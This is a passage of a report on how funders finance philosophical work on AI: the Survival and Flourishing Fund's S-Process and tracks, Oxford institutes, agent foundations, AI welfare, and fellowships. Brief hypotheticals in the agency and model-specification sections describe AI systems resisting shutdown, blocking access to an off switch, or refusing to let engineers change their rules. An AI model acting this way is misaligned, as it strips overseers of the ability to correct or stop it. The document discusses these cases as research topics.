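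3. Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much good he expects from letting that person direct another dollar.
4. Software hands out the money in small steps. At each step it picks the recommender whose next dollar Tallinn values most, then gives that dollar to the applicant for whom the recommender thinks it would do the most good, taking into account what the applicant has already received.
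5. Tallinn makes any final changes.

In this toy example with invented numbers, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, consider an evaluation group, a philosophy lab and a policy institute. Each list shows how much a recommender values giving an applicant its first $100,000, its second $100,000, and so on.

| | Evaluation group | Philosophy lab | Policy institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 7, 4, 1 | 6, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
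| Ben | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 2 | 8, 6, 1 |

The funder has $600,000, enough for six steps. He values successive steps directed by Ana at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and those directed by Ben at 9, 5 and 3. If he funds the six steps he values most, Ana directs four and Ben directs two.

| Step | Recommender (funder's value) | Where the $100,000 goes | Recommender's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana (10) | Evaluation group | 10 |
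| 2 | Ben (9) | Philosophy lab | 9 |
| 3 | Ana (8) | Evaluation group | 7 |
| 4 | Ana (6) | Evaluation group | 4 |
| 5 | Ben (5) | Policy institute | 8 |
| 6 | Ana (4) | Philosophy lab | 3 |

The evaluation group gets $300,000, the philosophy lab $200,000 and the policy institute $100,000. Averaging the two recommenders' numbers would have given each applicant $200,000. The S-Process favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about, whereas averaging helps those whom everyone quite likes. The fund said it aimed to favour applicants who excite at least one recommender in *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

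Ana can't gain influence by multiplying all her numbers by ten, because the software compares them only with one another. She could pretend to have no interest in the philosophy lab and hope that Ben would pay for it. But in this example the lab would end up with half as much, because Ben spends his second step on the policy institute. Mowshowitz (2026), who has served as a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that recommenders can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious.

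In 2025 the fund also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves, so part of the money went to consensus choices. But about a third of the entries on that year's list got all their money from a single track of recommenders.

The method depends on people drawing curves that match their judgments, and they can get this wrong. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), written by a 2026 recommender, reports that an experienced colleague's curves at first gave no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. The colleague changed some of the curves after someone objected. The recommender thought most mistakes were subtler than this.

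### Speculation Grants

A panel takes months, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets individuals, called "Speculators", make small grants on their own. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators and gives them budgets. Speculators approve requests throughout the year, and most organisations get the money within a month of approval.

Speculation Grants also affect which applications reach the panel. In 2026 an applicant needed one to be sure of consideration, unless a recommender added the application directly, which rarely happens. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that, of the applications evaluated in past rounds, over 95 per cent had received a Speculation Grant, so almost no applicants reached the panel without first convincing one person to give them a grant.

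Speculators' budgets can grow through what Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) calls "impact futures". In the simpler version on Habryka's platform, someone who makes an early grant of $10,000 gets that amount back in their budget if the project later wins money in the main round. A commenter on *when you donate can matter more than where* points out that repayment gives small donors a reason to look for projects that a large funder will pay for anyway, which they should otherwise avoid.

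A philosopher with an unusual idea needs only one Speculator to like it, but a Speculator who wants a bigger budget next year has some reason to back what he expects the panel to like.

The panel sometimes recommends less than an organization has already been awarded in Speculation Grants. In 2025, its process recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had already been awarded $433,911. Across the round, Speculation Grants exceeded the eventual recommendations by $590,000.

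### Main, Freedom and Fairness

The 2025 round had twelve recommenders: six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track is about preventing AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere. It covers free speech, privacy, private property and the right of territories to govern themselves, and its guidance refers applicants to Rawls's basic liberties. The Fairness Track is about using AI to "empower the disempowered", and covers monopoly, discrimination and who gets a say in governing AI. Of the three, it comes closest to political philosophers' questions about legitimate power. One of its recommenders, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, had earlier held a post on ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project.

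Altogether the round recommended $34.33 million.

| Source of recommendation | Fund's estimate | Amount recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Simulated average | none given | $3.58 million | – |

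The average Freedom recommender therefore directed nearly eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender. Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom recommenders more, or the Fairness recommenders may have found less they wanted to fund. The published totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

The $14 million directed through the Freedom Track doesn't measure Tallinn's spending on freedom, because every recommender could fund any eligible application. The fund says that recommenders crossed track boundaries a great deal. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, while those aimed only at fairness received $3.6 million, twice what the Fairness recommenders directed. Applications aimed at both received $10.71 million, and those aimed at neither received $18.91 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations,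 got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the Freedom Track.

About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which the fund introduced in 2025. Applicants who accepted matching received a boost in the calculation. The recommendation for MIRI included a matching pledge of $1,392,000. A well-known organisation can probably find the other donors needed to unlock the money more easily than a new philosophy lab, which might not know whom to ask.

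### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It set aside $10 million to $20 million for its Main Track and $2 million to $4 million each for its Freedom and Fairness tracks. It expected to announce grant recommendations for these tracks in September but does not appear to have published them by early October.

It also added three smaller rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, with results due by the end of November. They cover climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which means using technology to improve people's bodies and minds. The self-enhancement round explicitly invites philosophical research on how people should use such technology. The animal welfare round isn't limited to AI, but the fund argues that how people treat animals now may affect how AI systems treat all sentient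 life later. A moral philosopher could build a proposal on that argument, but would have to explain how a change in people's attitudes would affect a model's values.

*URGENT* (Shapira, 2026), an appeal for applications by one of the Main Track recommenders, explains Tallinn's own priorities. Some are restrictive, such as liability laws, limits on training and a global off switch. Others are constructive, including "protective moralities", moral ideas that might lead an AI nobody can control to treat people well. This is an unusually direct request for moral philosophy from a safety donor, although Shapira describes it as a last-ditch effort.

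The 2026 round attracted about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. Recommenders had to skim all of them and form opinions on at least 50, which the fund told them would take 30 hours. Spending all 30 hours on those 50 would allow 36 minutes for each, though in practice the job took longer. One recommender probably read no application in full, and *SFF is very suboptimal*, by the same recommender, says that panel members often relied on AI summaries. Applicants with subtle arguments therefore have reason to expect that someone will judge those arguments from a summary.

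The head of the company behind the process replied that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would compete with careful ones for attention. He also noted that Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May. Mowshowitz agreed with the specific criticisms but still thinks well of the fund overall. Even the critic guessed that the fund's grants produce more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget.

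### Few donors and familiar advisers

Moskovitz and Tallinn are also the two largest named donors to Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026 to run a version of the S-Process for many funders at once. They account for about $15 million of the roughly $24 million tentatively promised for its first round, and Tallinn's share depends on others giving $10 million. The platform charges fees totalling 5 per cent and expects to recommend grants by about 23 October.

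A few people have most of the money, so their dislikes affect which work gets funded. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* reports that Moskovitz has ruled out some areas, including governance organisations willing to work with the political right. It says he needn't fund anything he doesn't want to defend, but calls for a public list of what his staff would have liked to support. Such a list would help other donors fill the gaps and save some applicants time.

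Tallinn has a conflict of interest similar to Schmidt's. He invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, and Shapira describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Several of the restrictions he prioritises would probably cost Anthropic money, which is some reassurance. But a philosopher he funds would be criticising her own funder if she argued that nobody should invest in such companies.

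The donors may become less of a bottleneck. Mowshowitz expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Other funders are already running their own funding calls. Astralis Foundation is offering about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and it promises final decisions within eight weeks.

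More donors won't necessarily bring more variety if they all consult the same people. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, were both recommenders for Tallinn in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Habryka, another evaluator, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which received a recommendation of $1.3 million in Tallinn's 2025 round. There is no sign that Soares steered money to MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has barred recommenders from funding organisations in which they have a conflict of interest, and almost all of MIRI's money that year came from a track on which he didn't sit. But an outsider with a good idea still has to persuade people who have spent years reading and funding one another's work.

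A defender can reply that familiarity is useful evidence. Someone who has followed a researcher for ten years knows more about her than a stranger can learn in 36 minutes, and academic reviewers in a small field often know the applicants too. The recommenders also disagree about many things, and the S-Process lets each of them act on their own judgment without majority approval.

This works better for disagreements about how to prevent a catastrophe than for disagreements about whether preventing one should come first. A philosopher who thinks the worst thing about AI is that employers use it to watch workers might interest a Fairness recommender, but she would be competing for a share of 5 per cent of the money. She would probably have a better chance of funding from a research council.

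Philosophers who do get funded can receive excellent terms. Every entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list is for general support, whether of an organisation, a university lab or one person's research. A lab with this support can drop a question that turns out to be dull, or hire an engineer instead of a postdoctoral researcher, without asking the fund to approve a new project. None of the Templeton or Schmidt programmes described earlier offers philosophers that much freedom.

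Recipients' freedom to follow an argument wherever it leads may not last. They have to apply again for each new round, the recommenders change, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that past success doesn't guarantee another recommendation. A lab with one year of money therefore has to reach conclusions the next panel will like if it wants to be funded again.

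## Philosophical work that existential-risk funders have paid for

Between 2018 and 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed more than $24 million to two Oxford institutes where philosophers did much of the research. Most of the philosophy that safety funders pay for is on four subjects: the value of the long-term future, the theory of agency and cooperation, the moral status of AI systems, and the values those systems should have.

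The table gives examples from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. Some of the money depends on matching donations.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' worldview team | $166,000 | How moral assumptions change which causes look best |
| Forethought | $103,000 | How to prepare for very fast progress in AI |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $60,000 | Big-picture questions about humanity's future |
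| Six agent foundations groups and researchers | $1,667,000 in total | What it is for a system to have goals and act on them |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $200,000 | Conflict between AI systems and the suffering it could cause |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $149,000 | Which values people want AI to follow |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | $83,000 | Getting models to care about all sentient beings |

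### The long-term future

The previous section's estimate of 80,000 lives saved by one grant depends on two philosophical assumptions: that a tiny probability can be taken at face value, and that only people alive now count. If future people count too, the grant is worth far more. Funders who rely on such estimates have reason to pay someone to check these assumptions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study such questions. The institute says it helped start work on existential risk, AI alignment and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes awards to the institute from July 2018 of up to £13.4 million over three years. The largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity research and AI governance, so philosophy's share was much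 smaller than the total. Even so, the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* calls the gift the largest in its philosophy faculty's history.

Open Philanthropy (2017) had doubts about giving the institute more money because further funding might have diminishing returns. It thought much of the institute's best work came from Bostrom, whose own research was already funded and who gave junior staff little guidance.

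The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018, was closer to an ordinary academic department. It aimed to answer hard questions facing people who try to do the most good, and to persuade other academics to work on them. Open Philanthropy first gave it £2.4 million over five years, partly to hire three early-career researchers. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* records another $3.1 million in October 2023. These grants and two others whose amounts the two funders published total about $12 million.

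One of the institute's papers, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is about tiny probabilities. Beckstead had investigated Open Philanthropy's first grant to the institute. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or have a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000. Most people would take the second option. If the donor keeps accepting such trades, each offering ten times as many lives at 99 per cent of the previous probability, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 per cent after 460 trades and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

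If every step is an improvement, the last gamble seems better than saving 1,000 people for certain. The donor must either accept that, refuse a vastly larger gain at some step because of a slightly larger chance of failure, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. All three options are uncomfortable, but a safety funder has to lean towards the first.

David Thorstad, who also worked at the institute, challenged a different part of the case in *High Risk, Low Reward*. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, for ever. It would survive four more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ...). Removing all the risk from this century alone would raise the average to five. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, the same change would raise the average from 99 to 100. In this simple model, removing one century's risk adds one century to expected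 survival, whether the risk is high or low.

An extra century is worth having, but it isn't the astronomical benefit that some longtermists claim. The benefit is that large only if the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. People who think AI makes this century exceptionally dangerous may well believe this will happen, but they have to argue for it.

Thorstad's paper appeared in 2023, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support that October. The Global Priorities Institute also lists his papers criticising the idea of an intelligence explosion and the mathematics people use to estimate the value of reducing extinction risk. In at least this case, a safety funder paid for work that undermined the funder's own reasoning.

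Both institutes have closed. The philosophers who study these questions have moved to other organisations, usually with less funding. For example, the $60,000 in the table was for the organisation where Bostrom now works.

### Agency and cooperation

Agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically what a goal-directed system is, how it would reason about itself and when it would accept correction. Safety funders support it because tests may not reveal how a powerful system will behave, especially if the system can recognize a test. A good theory might rule out some dangerous designs before anyone builds them.

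Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, worked on how to build a system that lets people turn it off. A cleaning robot that prefers to finish cleaning has a reason to stop people from reaching its off switch, while one that prefers being off has a reason to press the switch itself. An engineer could try to make the robot exactly indifferent, but then the smallest advantage to either outcome would make the robot prefer that outcome.

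Thornley proposes that the robot should lack a preference between an early and a late shutdown instead of being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two identical jobs will take whichever pays a dollar more, but someone torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a philosopher will probably still be torn after a dollar's raise. A robot torn in this way has no reason to accept even a small loss to keep itself running.

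The traditional objection is that such an agent is irrational because other people can exploit it. It might swap a nursing job with the extra dollar for a philosophy job, then swap that for the nursing job without the dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. He and several colleagues have since trained simple simulated agents this way, so funding for philosophy eventually led to experiments. It remains unclear whether the approach works for a large language model.

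Other researchers study how AI systems with different goals could avoid fighting each other. The concern is that powerful systems acting for rival governments or companies might threaten each other and sometimes carry out the threats. According to Granted AI, the philanthropic fund Macroscopic Ventures committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University.

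Software has an unusual advantage in cooperating because one program may be able to read another's code. In some games, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. If one player uses a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the other has a good reason to use the same program, and neither has to trust the other's promises.

This technique could prevent a war, but it could also help two airlines' pricing agents keep fares high. A philosopher might ask which kinds of cooperation are fair to people outside the agreement. That question is less central to the safety case for the research, which is mostly about preventing disastrous conflict.

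### The welfare of AI systems

Eleos AI, a research non-profit, and New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy both study whether AI systems could have interests of their own. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long of Eleos, Jeff Sebo of the centre and colleagues argued that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will be morally significant in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies. Granted AI lists Eleos and the centre's earlier programme among Macroscopic's recipients but gives no amounts.

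Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on grants, has run the main open calls in this field. *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* (Freitas-Groff, 2025) announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview set up with Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund. Applications closed in July 2025. Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered one to two years' salary, mainly to computer scientists and neuroscientists, though exceptional legal scholars and applied social scientists could also apply. After the round closed, Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* still had about $2.5 million in vetted but unfunded projects.

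Longview's next call, *Request for Proposals: Research and Applied Work on Digital Minds*, closed on 24 July 2026. It offered research fellows up to $150,000 a year, and Longview expected typical project grants to start at between $50,000 and $2 million. The doctorates listed for the research fellowships included law and medicine but not philosophy, although philosophers could apply for project grants or career development fellowships.

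Longview also told philosophers that it preferred work on strategy, on what makes an experience good or bad, or on "normative and political questions about how society should respond to AI systems". Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, for example, could apply to study how many votes a self-copying artificial person should have. Longview was less likely to fund pure philosophy of mind, so someone with a new theory of consciousness would have to explain what people should do about it.

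Like Anil Seth, Longview worries that misplaced sympathy for AI systems could hinder safety, but also that people might ignore real suffering. It looked for applicants who understood how AI welfare relates to existential risk, and it also wanted to attract religious scholars, who might otherwise have applied to Templeton.

Moskovitz and Tuna were slower to support work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the moral status of digital minds, but in 2024 the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, decided not to fund it. The foundation said at the time that it was leaving several smaller areas and did not plan to enter new ones in the near term. By October 2025 it was willing to consider grants for work on digital minds.

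### Which values to give an AI

Coefficient Giving wants people to develop better model specifications and campaign for companies to adopt them. A specification could, for example, tell an AI agent what to do if it is doing a company's accounts and discovers that the finance director is stealing. The agent could inform the person who assigned the task, the company's board or the police. Informing the person who assigned the task is a bad choice if that person is the finance director, but an agent that calls the police whenever it suspects fraud could ruin innocent people.

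This is ordinary applied ethics, except that one rule may govern millions of agents at once. A safety funder will see a further danger in a rule that lets an agent act against its supervisors, because the agent might also use it to resist a shutdown it considers wrong.

The Meaning Alignment Institute tries to base such decisions on what many people think. It has asked members of the public which values a chatbot should consider in a difficult conversation, and which of two values is wiser in that situation. Their answers form a map of values from which developers can choose. This could work well where people tend to agree on what is wise, but the philosophical problem remains when a thoughtful minority disagrees.

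William D'Alessandro, a philosopher of science, wrote *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (2023) on a fellowship that was an unusual experiment in funding. He argued that an AI could follow a respectable set of moral duties and still be dangerous, although many people would expect an AI that follows strict moral rules to be safer than one that tries to bring about the best results. For example, a system that believes it must never deceive anyone might refuse to let engineers change its rules, in case the new rules allowed deception.

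### The Center for AI Safety's fellowship

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, tried to turn trained philosophers into safety researchers. Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022), in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, invited doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to apply for a programme from January to August 2023. Each fellow would get a $60,000 grant and a housing stipend, and have their student fees paid. Professors also took part, and guest speakers included the philosophers Peter Railton, Hilary Greaves and Shelly Kagan, as well as safety researchers from DeepMind.

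The fellows were supposed to find a confused idea in the safety literature, clarify it using philosophical methods, and publish the result to guide other researchers. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* records a grant of $1,433,000 in February 2023 for the fellowship, a technical workshop, and some competition prizes.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows wrote eighteen original papers, several of which were still drafts when the centre counted them. If the grant covered the whole fellowship and nothing else, it came to about $80,000 a paper. The fellows also received $50,000 for a workshop for philosophers and technical researchers, and the programme led to a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*.

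Some of their conclusions were reassuring. Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like power and self-preservation. Using decision theory, he found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to keep those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but he didn't find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He thought this gave only weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini went further and argued that language-model agents reduce the risk of catastrophe, partly because people can read and understand their plans.

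The centre doesn't appear to have published a list of where the fellows went afterwards. Several already had university jobs during the fellowship. Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor at Rutgers, Goldstein was an associate professor at the Australian Catholic University, and D'Alessandro had a research post in Munich. Thornley, who wrote about shutdown for the fellowship, was still publishing on it with the Global Priorities Institute in 2025. Long, who co-wrote one of the fellowship's papers, became the head of Eleos.

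This looks like a success for field-building, but it is hard to judge how much would have happened without the fellowship. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month before it began, and many philosophers became interested in AI that year without anyone paying them. The stipend probably made the biggest difference to doctoral students, who would otherwise have had to finish a thesis on something else. The journal issue may have helped them too, since philosophy departments hire largely on the basis of publications in journals that philosophers read.

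### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute runs a safety fund called the Alignment Project. Its first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each, and supported researchers in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). The institute expected to take new applications in summer 2026 for grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

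*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, says the project accepts conceptual work if it helps to answer either of two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute welcomes people from fields that have never worked on alignment, and says in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that applicants needn't choose a problem from its list. Granted AI reports that technical proposals in the first round competed with work drawing on philosophy and economics, but it is unclear how many philosophers won grants.

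Thornley's work on shutdown would fit the second question well. A proposal to study who should have the authority to shut down an AI system would qualify less easily, because the answer might not make the system any less likely to attempt something dangerous.

The terms also suit engineers better than philosophers. In the 2025 round, the UK AI Security Institute planned to pay monthly in arrears if researchers reported on agreed milestones. A philosopher can agree to deliver a draft by a set date but can't guarantee that its argument will work. The fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as well as governments, so an applicant who thinks these companies should stop building powerful AI would be asking for money that comes partly from them.

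### One donor, one host

The FTX Future Fund failed more abruptly than any other safety funder. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some of his colleagues. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who developed longtermism, advised it.

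FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's whole team resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. Lawyers for the bankrupt company later asked some recipients to return money they had received. A researcher who had left a job for one of these grants could therefore lose her salary and also be asked to repay money she had already spent.

Good Ventures caused a milder version of the same problem in 2024 when it stopped funding some areas. The change affected less than 5 per cent of its annual grants, and the foundation said the decision didn't reflect the value of the recipients' work. Open Philanthropy's leadership described heavy reliance on one funder as a structural risk.

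The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, had a generous donor, but Oxford's philosophy faculty barred it from raising money or hiring, starting in 2020. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, later wrote that much of the 2018 gift went unspent because the faculty had too little capacity to process appointments even before the freeze. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

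The institute blames "administrative headwinds", while the university told the Oxford Times that it regularly reviews how best to organise research. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* notes that the faculty's reasons for the freeze were not public. Those reasons might have been about management, money or the research itself.

Philosophers who want security need both more than one source of money and a host that will let them spend it. A second donor wouldn't have saved the Future of Humanity Institute, whose problem was its university, and other researchers lost their grants when FTX collapsed, however supportive their universities were. An independent non-profit doesn't need a university's permission to spend its money, but it gives up the libraries, students and permanent posts that a university can provide.

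The Global Priorities Institute's closure at the end of July 2025 is weaker evidence. The institute gave no reason on its farewell page, and Open Philanthropy wasn't its only funder. Many of its former researchers are continuing their work elsewhere, but its fellowships for young philosophers have ended.

### Questions that safety funders seldom support

These funders have paid for less work on how people should use power over one another now. The Global Priorities Institute's publication list has 40 philosophy papers under future generations and existential risk, 13 under risks from AI, and 9 under digital minds. It has 6 under political philosophy, and half of those refer to the long-term future or future people in their titles.

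In a list of 25 AI grants from Open Philanthropy, many of them made in 2025, no grant has "philosophy" or "ethics" in its title. Some of the grants may still fund normative work, especially the $5.4 million for Oxford's AI governance initiative. But most are for technical research, training or policy, such as $3.6 million to study trends in AI and $240,597 for work on chip export controls.

Three kinds of question seem particularly neglected:

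- what gives a company that runs a search engine or an AI agent the right to govern its users
- what employers owe to workers whom AI monitors or replaces
- when it is unfair for an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, a job or bail

Exceptions include the Future of Humanity Institute's published proposal that AI companies share extremely large profits with the rest of the world. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the Fairness recommenders also directed $170,000 to Angelina Wang's responsible AI lab at Cornell and $195,000 to the AI & Democracy Foundation. Neither received money from the Main or Freedom tracks.

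Safety funders can reasonably say that research on fairness and work is less neglected. This is a better reason not to fund research on biased lending, which has a large academic literature, than not to fund research on the authority of companies that run AI agents. If those agents come to handle most of people's shopping, travel and correspondence, the rules their makers choose now could be hard to change later, so a funder that cares about the long-term future has some reason to ask who should choose them.

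## The funders' priorities compared

The table compares the rules of five funders of AI research. The Schmidt Sciences column combines AI2050 with the humanities institute, and the Australian Research Council's award sizes are for its Future Fellowships.

| | John Templeton Foundation | Schmidt Sciences | Australian Research Council | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
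| Good or harm in view | Growth in virtue, freedom and spiritual knowledge | AI that benefits people; knowledge of human culture | Good research with some benefit to Australia | Fewer or milder global catastrophes | A lower chance of extinction, with tracks for freedom and fairness |
| Time horizon | A lifetime or longer | Up to 2050 for AI2050 | The applicant decides | The arrival of transformative AI | The long-term future |
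| Preferred output | Research, courses, films and podcasts | Tools, models and applied research | Academic research | Work that changes policy or practice | Whatever the recipient already does well |
| Who judges | Staff and trustees | Staff and outside experts | Academics, then a board | Staff | Recommenders whom Jaan Tallinn trusts |
| Size and length | About $250,000 to $3 million, for up to three years | $100,000 to $800,000 for one to three years (humanities) | A$184,174 to A$261,721 a year towards salary, plus up to A$60,000, for four years | $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years | $15,950 to $2,035,000 in 2025, with no fixed length |
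| Speed | Almost a year | From March to summer (humanities) | About five months after the reply to assessors (Linkage) | Up to six weeks to learn whether staff will investigate | Months for the panel; about a month after approval for a Speculation Grant |
| Main restrictions | 15 per cent overhead; rarely general support; hard to renew | 10 per cent overhead, and no ethics, in the humanities call | Career stage; national interest test | Must bear on catastrophe; governance call now closed | Some money depends on matching donations |

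The range for Templeton comes from *John Templeton Foundation Grant* (2025), a notice from the Keck School of Medicine of USC to its researchers, but actual grants vary more. Among the 74 grants outside the life sciences that the John Templeton Foundation lists for early 2025, the smallest was $212,294 and the largest $6,899,999, both for research on black holes. The median was about $1.2 million, compared with about $240,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. Templeton's typical grant is therefore larger than the technology donors', though the difference per year is smaller because Templeton's grants often have to last three years.

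Both funders also try to draw in money from other donors. Templeton usually won't renew a large grant unless someone else covers more than half the cost. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets applicants choose how much outside money they must raise for each dollar of a matching pledge. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, chose to raise four dollars for every one from Tallinn, so it needed almost $2.8 million from other donors to collect its full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose to raise one dollar for every three from Tallinn, so it needed only $90,000 to collect $270,000.

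Funders also differ in how they treat disagreement among judges. At the Australian Research Council, where 15 per cent of fellowship applications succeed, two hostile reports would very probably lead to rejection. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publicly disown a grant that still goes ahead. At least two of them disowned its recommendation of $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company.

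### Counting the grants

Four published lists give a rough idea of how much AI research each funder supports and how much of it is philosophical, which the funders' rules don't show. The lists cover the John Templeton Foundation's grants from early 2025, Schmidt Sciences' 23 humanities teams, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations, and the eight AI safety projects that CIFAR announced in March 2026. CIFAR isn't a research council, but it was distributing government money to academics, as a council does.

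A grant concerns AI if the funder's description mentions AI or, where there is no description, if the title does. It is also normative or philosophical if it funds work on a question that evidence alone couldn't answer about the nature of AI or how people should build, use or govern it. For example, a study of whether export controls on chips slow down Chinese developers wouldn't count, but a study of whether it is fair to slow them down would. General support isn't tied to a specific question, so the recipient's main subject is used instead.

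| List | Grants and money | Concern AI | Also normative or philosophical |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Templeton Foundation, early 2025 (without life sciences) | 74; $117.4 million | 2; $3.85 million | 1; $3.6 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, humanities teams, 2025 | 23; $11 million | 23; $11 million | 0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 88; $34.3 million | 26 to 83; $13.9 million to $31.2 million | 13; $2.6 million |
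| CIFAR, 2026 | 8; just over $1 million | 8; just over $1 million | 3; about $0.4 million |

Only about 3 per cent of the Templeton money went to projects with AI in the title, two in all and both in the character area. None of the 15 grants for individual freedom or the 14 for religion, science and society mentioned AI. The new Intelligence Venture will probably raise the share, though some of its money will go to research on bees.

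The range for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is wide because some recipients' names don't show whether they work on AI. Twenty-six have AI, machine learning or machine intelligence in their names, but that count leaves out METR, which tests what AI models can do and was recommended for $548,000. Only five have names that clearly indicate other work, such as biology, longevity or feeding people after a disaster, so the true figure is probably closer to 83.

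Seven of the fund's 13 philosophical entries are for agent foundations and total $1.67 million. The other six total $900,000 and are Angelina Wang's responsible AI lab at Cornell, the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, Forethought, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Compassion in Machine Learning. Philosophy therefore received about 7 per cent of the round, or less than 3 per cent if agent foundations is counted as mathematics.

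All of CIFAR's projects concern AI because CIFAR asked for research on AI safety. Three also address normative questions: who should govern AI in Indigenous communities, whether it is ethical to tailor factual corrections to each person, and how a community should steer a model's behaviour. Schmidt Sciences' score of zero also reflects the purpose of the programme. Its AI2050 programme, which supports several philosophers, would score higher.

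Templeton's one philosophical grant, to the Purdue psychologist Louis Tay, is larger than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 13 put together. Tay worries about unhealthy attachments to chatbots, which Brouk, in *$3.5M grant to aid Purdue Psychological Sciences researcher’s examination of AI*, compares to the film *Her*, about a lonely man who falls in love with one. According to the John Templeton Foundation's project abstract, chatbots designed to please people in the short term may cause "moral atrophy". The team will consult experts from several disciplines on how to design chatbots that promote virtue, then build some and test their effects over time, using evidence such as videos and phone use.

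The project counts as normative or philosophical research because its first question, what an "ethically guided" chatbot would be like, is partly conceptual. Experiments can show whether a chatbot makes people more grateful, but not whether it should encourage someone to feel grateful to a bad employer. Still, most of the $3.6 million will presumably pay for building and testing.

### Three borderline cases

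The other Templeton grant, Anna Leshinskaya's $257,797 for "Moral virtues and human flourishing in the age of AI", is harder to classify because the John Templeton Foundation abstract that appears to go with it describes a much more technical project than the title suggests. Researchers will collect people's audio journals, their choices in hundreds of moral dilemmas, and their answers to questionnaires about their values. They will use these to build formal models of how each person reasons, then check whether language models reason the same way.

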